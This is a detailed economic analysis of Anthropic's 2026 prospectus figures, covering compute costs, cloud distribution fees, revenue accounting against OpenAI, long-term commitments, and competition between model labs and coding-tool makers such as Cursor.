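For each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic incurred 58 cents of compute costs and 45 cents of other costs, a loss of 3 cents. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments" and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations to charity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third.

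The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of who captures value. About $21.9 billion of it came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Those notes became worth more as Anthropic's valuation rose, and under accounting rules the increase counts as a loss. By contrast, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months.

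### The price of renting at short notice

The $5.0 billion of short-term compute was about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic wrote that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the amendment lists a price of up to $13 an hour for one GPU, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells.

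CoreWeave, a neocloud, gave investors a similar picture in November. It was selling some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt a year, while prices on new four- or five-year contracts were moving to $20–25 million. Short-term capacity therefore cost 1.6 to 2 times as much. If Anthropic paid the same premium, its $5.0 billion of compute would have cost $2.5–3.1 billion on long contracts. Revenue per dollar of compute would have been between 2.12 and 2.30, slightly above the second-quarter figure, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.3–1.9 billion instead of a loss.

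So the decline in the ratio could come entirely from what Anthropic's suppliers were able to charge, rather than from its customers paying too little. The top price in the amendment is above the $12.25 an hour that SemiAnalysis took as the most a customer would pay for a Rubin chip, although the amendment's price may be for a different chip and a short period.

### Why 1.72 isn't a gross margin

A company that earns $1.72 for each dollar of direct cost has a gross margin of 42%. Gross margin should count only the compute that serves customers, but Anthropic's compute expense also includes training, research and its own staff's use of Claude, so its gross margin is higher than 42%.

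How much higher depends on what share of the compute served customers, which the published figures don't show. The gross margin in the third quarter was about 61% if two thirds of that quarter's compute served customers, and about 71% if half did. SemiAnalysis's estimates from May, which run from the low 60s to just over 70%, fit that range.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of the tokens Anthropic served in the first half of the year much lower, at $2.4 billion, which would make the gross margin about 85%. That margin isn't reliable, because the article also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. The two costs total $12.1 billion, but Sacra's figures imply only $8.9 billion of compute expense for the same half-year, so at least one of Kahn's numbers must cover something different.

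None of these margins includes the fees that Anthropic pays cloud providers for selling Claude. Anthropic counts those as a sales and marketing cost.

### Sixteen cents for the reseller

Customers bought $2.16 billion worth of Claude through Amazon and Google in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. These sales made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees, or 16 cents per dollar of these sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share sold through cloud marketplaces at 48% for the first half of 2026.

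The fees have grown faster than Anthropic planned. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) cites a forecast of $1.9 billion in fees for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027. If Anthropic paid 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales and the cloud share of its sales did not change, it would have owed more than $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026 alone. PYMNTS puts the 2024 fees at $1.3 million, about 1 cent per dollar of that year's cloud sales. If that is right, the clouds' terms got much tougher once Claude became popular, though the two years' figures may not count the same payments.

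Anthropic told investors that no single organisation could easily reach as many customers. But the clouds also handle much of the billing. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic also warned that cloud providers can see its prices and contract terms, and that this could affect how they allocate compute and how hard they promote Claude.

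Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models, but they also invest in the company, supply its computing power and compete with it. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake at about $74 billion on paper, based on a February valuation that Anthropic has since far exceeded. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google sells its own Gemini models alongside Claude, and Amazon sells OpenAI's.

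Owning part of Anthropic gives Amazon only a weak reason to keep the fees it charges Anthropic low. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%. If Amazon charges Anthropic another dollar, it gains the dollar and loses at most 12 cents through its shares. Amazon's influence as an owner is also limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

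### Gross revenue, net revenue and OpenAI

Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through AWS and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic can report $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing cost (gross reporting) or $84 of revenue (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that American accounting rules permit both. Anthropic reports gross because it sets the price and is responsible for the service, which makes it what accountants call the principal in the sale.

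OpenAI has usually reported only its own share of partners' sales. It told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report that 龙 cites. The difference was $351 million in 2025, so the claim was exaggerated for that year, but it is true at Anthropic's current sales rate.

Anthropic and OpenAI often quote annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. In early September, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gave figures above $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Sacra estimates that Anthropic reached $80 billion at the end of October. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier.

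A higher figure of $70 billion for OpenAI circulated in September, but it counted partners' sales in full, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, an October Axios article. The first two rows of the table below therefore put the companies on the same basis. The net figure for Anthropic assumes that cloud providers sell 48% of its output and keep 16 cents of each dollar from those sales.

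| Billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, partners' sales counted in full | 80 | 70 |
| Annualised revenue, after the partners' share | about 74 | 50 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10 |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | +2.5 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's published revenue of $80 billion is $30 billion more than OpenAI's $50 billion, but the two companies normally count revenue differently. Anthropic's lead is $10 billion if both report gross revenue and about $24 billion if both report net. The choice of method changes OpenAI's figure more, because its partners seem to keep a much larger share of what their customers spend.

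Based on third-quarter figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 cents. The companies may not adjust for the same costs, but the gap is too wide for accounting choices to explain. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI also has to pay for ChatGPT's many free users, who bring in no subscription revenue. The Decoder puts OpenAI's expected spending on servers for the year at around $45 billion.

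### What AWS earns from Claude

A cloud provider that resells Claude gets more than the 16-cent fee, because Anthropic pays separately for the provider's machines that run the service. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the deal behind Bedrock, Amazon's model catalogue, as a flat fee for the machines plus a share of the revenue, with further terms that apply when sales pass certain levels.

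Bedrock is riskier for Amazon than ordinary rental because no customer has promised to use the machines for five years, but it is much more profitable when demand is strong. Ontiveros and colleagues, who work at or with SemiAnalysis, estimate that each megawatt of Bedrock capacity brought in about $26 million a year in Claude sales in early 2026, which gave Bedrock an operating margin of roughly 55%. AWS as a whole had a margin of about 39% in the third quarter.

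SemiAnalysis estimates that Bedrock supplied only 4% of AWS's revenue in the first quarter but 30% of the yearly increase in AWS's gross profit. At least 80–90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. AWS's operating margin rose by about two percentage points in one quarter, while most other cloud providers' margins were flat or falling. Most of these numbers are SemiAnalysis's estimates, but Amazon published the rise in AWS's margin.

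If a customer spends a dollar on Claude through AWS and the machine time costs Anthropic 35 cents, Amazon would receive roughly 51 cents, including its distribution fee, and Anthropic would keep the other 49. At a 55% operating margin, Amazon would make about 28 cents of profit after paying for its chips, buildings and power. Anthropic has to pay for staff, research and the next model out of its 49 cents, and in the third quarter those costs used up all of it.

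Google Cloud's 36% margin looks better than it should in this comparison. Ontiveros and colleagues point out that Google Cloud gets the revenue from selling Gemini through its API, but Alphabet records much of the cost of developing Gemini elsewhere. Those costs go into a shared research line, which totaled $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's accounts include its training costs, so comparing the two operating margins makes model development look less profitable than it is.

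The cloud providers depend on the labs too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $2 trillion in contracted future sales at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

### Lower prices, higher revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Anthropic estimated that it would have risen by another $600 million without "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts". By that estimate, lower prices reduced third-quarter revenue by about 3.4%, much less than the 41% fall in average token prices that Ramp measured.

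This is some evidence of pricing power, but the September price cut on Claude Opus, which made the sample coding job 37% cheaper, applied to only nine days of the third quarter. The fourth quarter will be a much better test.

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic can cope with lower prices if use of Claude grows faster than prices fall. That would protect Anthropic's revenue but not necessarily its profit. In the third quarter, its revenue grew 47% while its compute expense grew about 78%.

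Growth had been 144% in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again. If model quality was the main cause, Anthropic's pricing power depends on its latest release, and a few months with a weaker model slowed its growth a lot.

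### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's biggest customers became less important as it grew. In 2025, two of them each accounted for 12% of revenue, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed these were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed it. Both products also offer competitors' models.

In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and the top five together accounted for about 25%. Their share was about 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. Losing any one customer would hurt Anthropic less than losing either of its two largest would have in 2025.

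Anthropic's existing customers also spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. This shows that they find Claude useful, but not that they would stay if Anthropic charged more or a rival released a better model.

Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term agreement and can cut their spending at short notice. About 79% of revenue came from usage-based billing and 21% from subscriptions. In 2025, subscriptions brought in $789 million, or about 17% of Anthropic's revenue, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to sign more customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending in return for lower token prices, much as cloud providers do. At the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in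 June.

Anthropic might also turn away customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimated that they supplied 5–7% of its revenue over nine months, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion.

### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the end of 2025, its non-cancellable commitments for hosting and compute were $54.6 billion.

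EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the timing and terms.

| Part of the commitments | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Due after that, up to the end of 2030 | about 378 |
| Due from 2031, nearly all by 2045 | about 448 |
| Total | 895.4 |
| Amount in the total that Anthropic can terminate or that depends on conditions | 213.8 |
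| Further estimated payments outside the total | 150–175 |

Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the machines. Amodei had described this kind of bet to Dwarkesh Patel, and the contracts show how large it has become.

The $378 billion is about $116 billion a year. If Anthropic spent only that much on compute and still earned $1.72 per dollar of compute, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, or three times its third-quarter rate. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can cover next year's payments, but the later ones depend on growth or new investors.

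Long contracts should also make compute cheaper. Anthropic expects its own dedicated data-centre capacity to replace the expensive short-term rentals that caused most of the third-quarter loss. Some long-term finance is still expensive. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips designed by Google, has an arrangement that covers chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. The interest is added to the debt, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.54 billion.

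### Tunguz's division of gross profit

Anthropic's accounts cover one company, but Tunguz has used public filings to estimate how a chain of companies divides the gross profit from AI. He converts each layer's prices to dollars per watt of capacity per year. A data centre charges $1.98 including power, a neocloud charges $9, and an inference vendor, which runs models for other companies, charges $15. He assumes an application firm has a gross margin of 40%, which makes the final price $25.

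Each layer's gross profit is its price minus the price of the layer below. The last column repeats the calculation with a 20% application margin.

| Layer | Price per watt per year | Gross profit | Share | Share if the application margin is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $0.80 | $0.80 | 3% | 4% |
| Data centre | $1.98 | $1.18 | 5% | 6% |
| Neocloud | $9 | $7.02 | 28% | 37% |
| Inference vendor | $15 | $6 | 24% | 32% |
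| Application firm | $25 | $10 | 40% | 20% |

The 40% share for applications is the 40% margin that Tunguz assumed. His method counts all of the power plant's revenue as profit, so the gross profits always add up to the final price, and the application firm's share always equals its margin. A 40% margin is plausible, since it is close to the 38% that Upstarts Media found for 2025, but the result can't be evidence that application firms capture the most value.

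Tunguz notes that the neocloud's 28% leaves out the cost of its chips. In the third quarter, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and depreciation and amortisation of $1.89 billion, or 52% of revenue. Taking 52% off the $9 price reduces the neocloud's profit from $7.02 to about $2.40. CoreWeave also paid $846 million in interest and reported a net loss of $709 million.

Most of that missing $4.65 per watt pays for equipment, and much of it goes to Nvidia and its suppliers, which Tunguz does not include as a layer. If the full $4.65 were spent on Nvidia's products at a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would earn about $3.50 in gross profit per watt per year, more than the neocloud that buys the chips.

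The inference vendor isn't a good stand-in for Anthropic either. Tunguz models a company that runs a fairly efficient model with 552 billion parameters, has no training costs, and charges no frontier premium. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $42 per watt of its total compute in the second quarter, almost three times the vendor's $15. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, Anthropic was paying roughly $20 per watt.

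With those numbers and the same 40% application margin, the final price would be $70. The model developer's share would rise from 24% to 31%, and the compute provider's would be 26%, before accounting for chip or training costs. This calculation still overstates the role of application firms, because Anthropic sells many of its products directly to users.

When chips are scarce, Anthropic can afford to pay more for them than Tunguz's inference vendor can. New long-term contracts cost $20–25 per watt per year, so the vendor would lose at least $5 per watt unless it raised its $15 price. Anthropic can pay that much and still have money left for research. At the short-term price of more than $40, however, its average revenue would barely cover its rent.

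### How the analogies fit the accounts

Amodei's comparison with cloud providers is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's contracts. AWS has a backlog of about three years of sales, while the $13.8 billion that Anthropic's customers have committed to spend equals about 75 days of sales at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic has signed for capacity without the long customer commitments that let a cloud provider plan new buildings, so it depends on customers continuing to buy.

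Anthropic more closely resembles a supplier to the clouds, and so far it is doing well in that role. It sets its own prices, keeps 84 cents of each dollar before compute costs, and sells on three rival clouds. Snowflake's operating loss was about 42% of its revenue, while Anthropic's in the third quarter was 3%. The share of Anthropic's sales made through clouds barely changed between 2025 and early 2026, after rising quickly.

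Anthropic's financial position looks nothing like Microsoft's in 1997, when Microsoft had an operating margin of 45% and needed little capital. Anthropic's income comes mostly from metered use, which customers can move to another developer one request at a time. Compared with the iPhone business, Anthropic is more like the app developers who pay Apple. Cloud providers take 16 cents of each dollar of Claude they sell, about the same as Apple's 15% commission on a subscription after the first year. Anthropic would look more like Apple if other companies paid it for access to Claude's users, but nearly all of its revenue comes from usage charges and subscriptions.

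Semiconductors are a closer match. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest when its models were clearly ahead and slowed when users were less impressed, as one would expect if customers pay for the leading model. Its third-quarter loss was largely due to suppliers being able to charge more during a shortage, the risk SemiAnalysis identified when it calculated how much Nvidia could raise its prices.

Like airlines, Anthropic has fixed costs and customers who can leave at any time. If its average price in the third quarter had been 15% lower, with no extra use and no savings on compute, its adjusted operating profit would have been eliminated. But unlike an airline in a price war, it increased its revenue by 47% in three months while cutting prices. Compute was scarce then, and much of the capacity that Anthropic and its rivals have ordered has yet to arrive.

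## Coding tools: model developers and application firms in each other's markets

Coding tools are the clearest example of model developers and application firms entering each other's markets. In early 2025, Anthropic sold models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, while building a competing tool. Cursor then trained its own models to buy less from Anthropic. By the end of 2026, Cursor belonged to SpaceX, which also develops models.

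### Cursor grows on bought models

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing software. A programmer describes a change in plain English, and Cursor finds the relevant files, sends them to a model and puts the model's edits into the code. Its maker, Anysphere, released it in 2023 and paid OpenAI and Anthropic for most of its model use. The company's annualised revenue passed $100 million in January 2025 and $1 billion that November.

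Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 monthly plan included 500 fast requests to leading models, or 4 cents each. This pricing worked while a request meant one question and one answer. With agents, a single request could set off dozens of model calls, and Cursor had to pay for all of them.

In June, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of model use at the developers' list prices. It estimated that a typical user would get about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which works out to 9 cents each. Some subscribers used up their allowance within days and got unexpected bills. Cursor apologised on 4 July and offered refunds.

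The new plan limited Cursor's losses on heavy users but left it little margin. A subscriber who paid $20 and used the whole allowance cost Cursor $20, less any discount it had negotiated. Any profit had to come from those discounts and from people who used less than they paid for. According to press reports in April 2026, Cursor's gross margin had recently turned from negative to slightly positive. It made money on large companies but still lost money on individuals.

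### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, a smaller competitor, lost nearly all of its direct access to Claude in 2025. Anthropic cut it off after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

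OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some of his colleagues. Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access.

An application firm that holds the customer's contract can usually switch the model its product uses, as Harvey did. Windsurf also held its customers' contracts, but many of its users specifically wanted Claude, so Anthropic, which supplied it, could damage the product within a week.

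### Claude Code overtakes Cursor

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and to everyone in May. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) describes how it reads a customer's code, plans a task with several steps and carries it out. The user describes the result they want and may never open an editor.

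Amodei told Patel that Claude Code began as an internal tool. Early in 2025, he thought Anthropic's models had become good enough to speed up its own research, and he encouraged staff to experiment. Nearly everyone at the company was soon using it, so Anthropic decided to sell it. Anthropic's programmers could report problems the same day, and some of what they learned went into the next model. Cursor's engineers also used their own product, but they couldn't retrain Claude.

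The table gives annualised revenue in billions of dollars. Cursor's last figure is a projection from the $608 million it earned in its first 48 days under SpaceX.

| Date | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.1 | – |
| June 2025 | 0.5 | – |
| September 2025 | – | over 0.5 |
| November 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 2 | over 2.5 |
| August–September 2026 | about 4.6 | – |

In February 2026, Claude Code was writing 4% of public code changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. O'Laughlin and colleagues expected it to pass 20% by the end of the year. Cursor was still growing quickly, so Claude Code took the lead mostly by winning new spending.

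Anthropic also had a price advantage that Cursor couldn't match. It sold Claude Code subscriptions for up to $200 a month. Forbes reported in March 2026 that, by Cursor's estimate, a $200 subscriber could use as much as $5,000 of computing a month. If Cursor was counting at list prices, Anthropic's cost would be lower, perhaps $2,000 at a 60% gross margin, and few subscribers use the maximum. But Cursor had to pay close to list price for the same tokens. Economists call this a margin squeeze, in which a supplier sells to the public for less than its business customers can afford to charge.

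In January 2026, Anthropic stopped other companies' coding tools from running on Claude subscriptions, so Claude use in those tools was billed at API prices. OpenAI has taken the opposite approach with a program that lets ChatGPT subscribers use their allowance in partners' apps.

### Cursor makes its own models

Cursor released Composer, its first model for agent work, in October 2025. Composer 2 followed in March 2026 at 50 cents per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus. Within a day or so, a user found a model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi, and said that Cursor's own further training made up about three quarters of the computing behind the finished model.

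Cursor had an unusually good source of training data because it could see which edits programmers kept and which they undid. The April reports credited Composer and other cheap models with improving Cursor's gross margin. Cursor kept selling Claude and GPT because many customers still wanted them for difficult work.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in June 2026 and closed the deal on 14 August. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, gives an implied value of $60 billion, all in SpaceX shares. That is about 13 times Cursor's annualised revenue after the deal. SpaceX's accounts list a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards for employees who stay.

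SpaceX had its own Grok models and a lot of compute, but far fewer programmers used its coding tools. The companies were already working together and had released Grok 4.5 in July.

OpenAI responded on 28 August in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It proposed to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and said it wouldn't provide future models. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated them.

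European law was little help to Cursor's customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a supplier, not those a supplier drops.

AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access past its deadline, with no end date. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build and combined it with its own terminal tool, which also runs models from Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell promised to keep offering a choice of models, though that choice now depends on companies that all sell competing tools. Ehsan thinks programmers liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral, which would give Truell good reason to keep his promise.

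### Why both sides crossed over

The two-layer example from the opening section shows why model developers and application firms entered each other's markets. Demand is P = 10 − Q, and a model call costs the developer 2. The table assumes that the two companies' applications are equally good.

| Situation | Final price | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays in its own layer | 8 | 8 | 4 |
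| Application firm has its own model, at 4 per call | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Developer has its own application | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Both have entered, application firm's model costs 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Both have entered, application firm's model costs 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The model developer and the application firm each gain by entering the other's market, and the application firm gains even if its model is worse. Each therefore has a reason to move first and to fear that the other will.

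In the fourth row, the developer sells its application for just under 4, and the application firm can't match that price because its model costs it 4 per call. A second-rate model helps a firm bargain with a supplier but does little to protect it from a competitor. Cursor needed a model about as good and as cheap as Anthropic's. Building one takes far more compute than a startup can easily buy, and SpaceX had that compute.

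In the last row, the customers get everything. Real coding tools differ enough that some buyers will pay more for one of them, so the companies haven't reached that point. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX now all sell coding tools, and all but Microsoft rely mainly on their own models.

### What a supplier risks by competing with its customers

Legal software has followed a similar course. Spellbook, a Canadian company, sells AI that drafts and reviews contracts. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world’s contracts with AI* that the company's chief executive described a new contract tool in June 2026 as "bigger" than its first product. After Anthropic launched a rival legal product, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, Forbes reported in November.

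Suppose an application firm has sales of $200 million a year and buys $100 million of model use from one developer, which spends $40 million serving it and so makes a gross profit of $60 million. The developer then launches a competing product at the same price, and the application firm moves 70% of its remaining model use elsewhere in response. If the developer wins 30% of the customers, it makes $48 million on them and about $13 million on what the application firm still buys. The total is about the same as the original $60 million, before paying any salespeople. If the developer wins only 10% of the customers, its gross profit falls to about $32 million.

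Anthropic came out well ahead in coding because it won a large share of the market and Cursor's users kept asking for Claude. Its move into law is riskier because lawyers buy more slowly than programmers, and Anthropic's staff can't test a legal product in their daily work as they did with Claude Code. Amodei gave Patel a similar reason why Anthropic hadn't launched a drug company.

OpenAI, Spellbook's new supplier, is also its competitor. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of its best model with settings and tools for legal work. OpenAI offers it both to law firms and to API customers such as Harvey and Legora, so it earns something whether a lawyer works in ChatGPT or in Harvey. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the launch included 26 plugins from legal software companies, though OpenAI named only four of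 them.

An application firm may not find a frontier model from a company that doesn't compete with it. This limits how much business a model developer loses by entering its customers' market, because the other developers have usually entered it too. Open-weight models are the main exception, and both Cursor and Harvey turned to them.

### Established software firms

Anthropic also moved into office work on 12 January 2026, when it launched Cowork, which applies the methods of Claude Code to files and documents. O'Laughlin and colleagues report that four engineers built it in ten days, with Claude Code writing most of the code. That is very little labor for entering a new market, but competitors can build software just as quickly.

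Investors reacted sharply when Anthropic added plugins for particular professions, including one for legal work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters fell about 16% and shares in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell about 14%. Salesforce lost around a quarter of its market value in the first two months of the year.

The companies' revenue was still growing. Salesforce's sales rose 10% to $41.5 billion in the year to January 2026. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling internal requests, reported in April that its subscription revenue had grown 22%, but its shares fell about 18% the next day.

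Share prices can fall while revenue holds up, because a share price depends mostly on profits many years away. Suppose a company will earn $100 million next year and investors want a 12% return. If they expect profits to grow 8% a year forever, the company is worth $2.5 billion ($100 million ÷ (0.12 − 0.08)). If they lower that forecast to 6%, it is worth $1.67 billion, a third less, although next year's profit hasn't changed. Business software contracts also often last several years, so customers who want to leave can't always do so immediately. The share prices show that investors became afraid of AI, but the revenue shows that customers hadn't left in large numbers up to spring 2026.

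O'Laughlin and colleagues argue that AI agents make it easier for customers to leave their software suppliers, because agents can move data to another system, don't need to learn a new interface, and can connect programs that didn't work together before. They think Microsoft is especially exposed, because it charges for Office by the user and also rents computing to the labs that threaten Office. Microsoft told investors that its cloud would have grown by more than 40% if it had given all its newest AI chips to cloud customers. It kept some for Copilot and research instead, which suggests that it takes the threat to its applications seriously.

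### Can products hold customers better than models do?

Narayanan and Kapur expect selling model calls to become a commodity business, but they forecast that the labs will earn lasting profits by moving into products, as business software companies have. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Tunguz similarly thinks the labs should control the customer interface, even if that means reselling competitors' models, and learn from the data on which model handles each request best.

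Narayanan and Kapur list several sources of lock-in but doubt most of them. Coding is a good test because the labs' products have advanced furthest in that market.

Stored context comes first on their list, but in coding the most important context is the code itself, which customers keep in their own systems. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese report on the renaming, says the terminal version of Grok Build can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue conversations begun in Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A programmer can therefore switch to Grok Build partway through a job.

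Narayanan and Kapur think the lock-in could be much stronger with "digital workers" such as Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. They compare an agent that works with every team in a company to an employee whom the company can't fire, because it picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. This is plausible, but businesses can see the danger and may insist on being able to export what the agent has learned. Agents could also help customers switch from Anthropic, just as they help customers leave Salesforce.

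App and plugin ecosystems have so far given the labs little lock-in. The GPT Store failed to keep developers, and Narayanan and Kapur consider Claude's plugins too thin to make switching hard. Training on customers' work could create stronger lock-in. Most businesses still refuse to allow it, but Narayanan and Kapur note that a lab needs only one willing customer in each industry to begin. Application firms can learn from their users too, as Cursor had already shown with Composer.

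Contracts can tie customers to a lab as they do to a cloud provider, but large customers' purchasing departments look for clauses that do this, and competition authorities can read them. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to purchases equal to only about 75 days of its sales, so this kind of lock-in is still weak. Google and Microsoft can add AI to office subscriptions that customers already have, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't do.

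The effect of habit is harder to judge. People who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it, and O'Laughlin and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has noticed his ability to write code by hand starting to "atrophy". But that makes him dependent on coding tools in general, not on Claude Code in particular. Many programmers moved from GitHub Copilot to Cursor and then to Claude Code within about two years.

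Programmers can also test whether code works. Narayanan and Kapur expect habit and reputation to matter more where buyers can't easily check quality, as with legal advice. That may be why legal AI companies spend money on publicity, which LawFuel says includes celebrity ambassadors and baseball stadiums. The leading companies in that market are together worth about $20 billion.

Some labs hope to charge for results instead of tokens. To explain the appeal, Amodei told Patel that advice to restart a Mac might be worth a few cents, while a suggestion to move one part of a drug molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars, even though both might take the same number of tokens.

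Charging for results is difficult because results are hard to measure. If a vendor charges for each customer complaint it resolves, it has a reason to close complaints it hasn't fixed, and the customer has a reason to put several problems into one complaint. Charging for results also doesn't create pricing power. If two vendors can each resolve a complaint at a cost of 10 cents and one charges a dollar, the other can offer to do it for 50 cents. Narayanan and Kapur accept this, and treat charging for results as a way to earn more from customers who already find it hard to leave.

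Claude Code's success is good evidence that a lab can win customers with a product, but not yet that the product will keep them. Claude Code's revenue could fall quickly if another company made a better coding agent. Narayanan and Kapur are forecasting how the industry will look once models improve more slowly, so the coding market in 2026 can't prove them right or wrong.

### Will the labs keep selling through the API?

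Nathan Lambert's forecast, which Narayanan and Kapur summarise, goes further than their own view. He expects customers who do the most advanced work to pay high prices for the labs' products, and everyone else to use open models. To protect those products, he expects the labs to let their API businesses shrink.

A lab could do this by keeping its best models for itself, at least for a while. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in its own coding products weeks before offering it through the API. OpenAI later refused to supply Cursor with Astra, but it said this was because it distrusted SpaceX, and it sells Astra to other API customers.

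Amodei argued to Patel that the API will last longer than many people think. Any product suits a certain range of model abilities and can become outdated when models improve. Chatbots are already reaching that point, because a smarter model doesn't help the average user much. The API lets outsiders try whatever has just become possible. He imagines a thousand people experimenting. A hundred of them start companies, ten succeed on a large scale, and two or three of those become the main way people use that generation of models.

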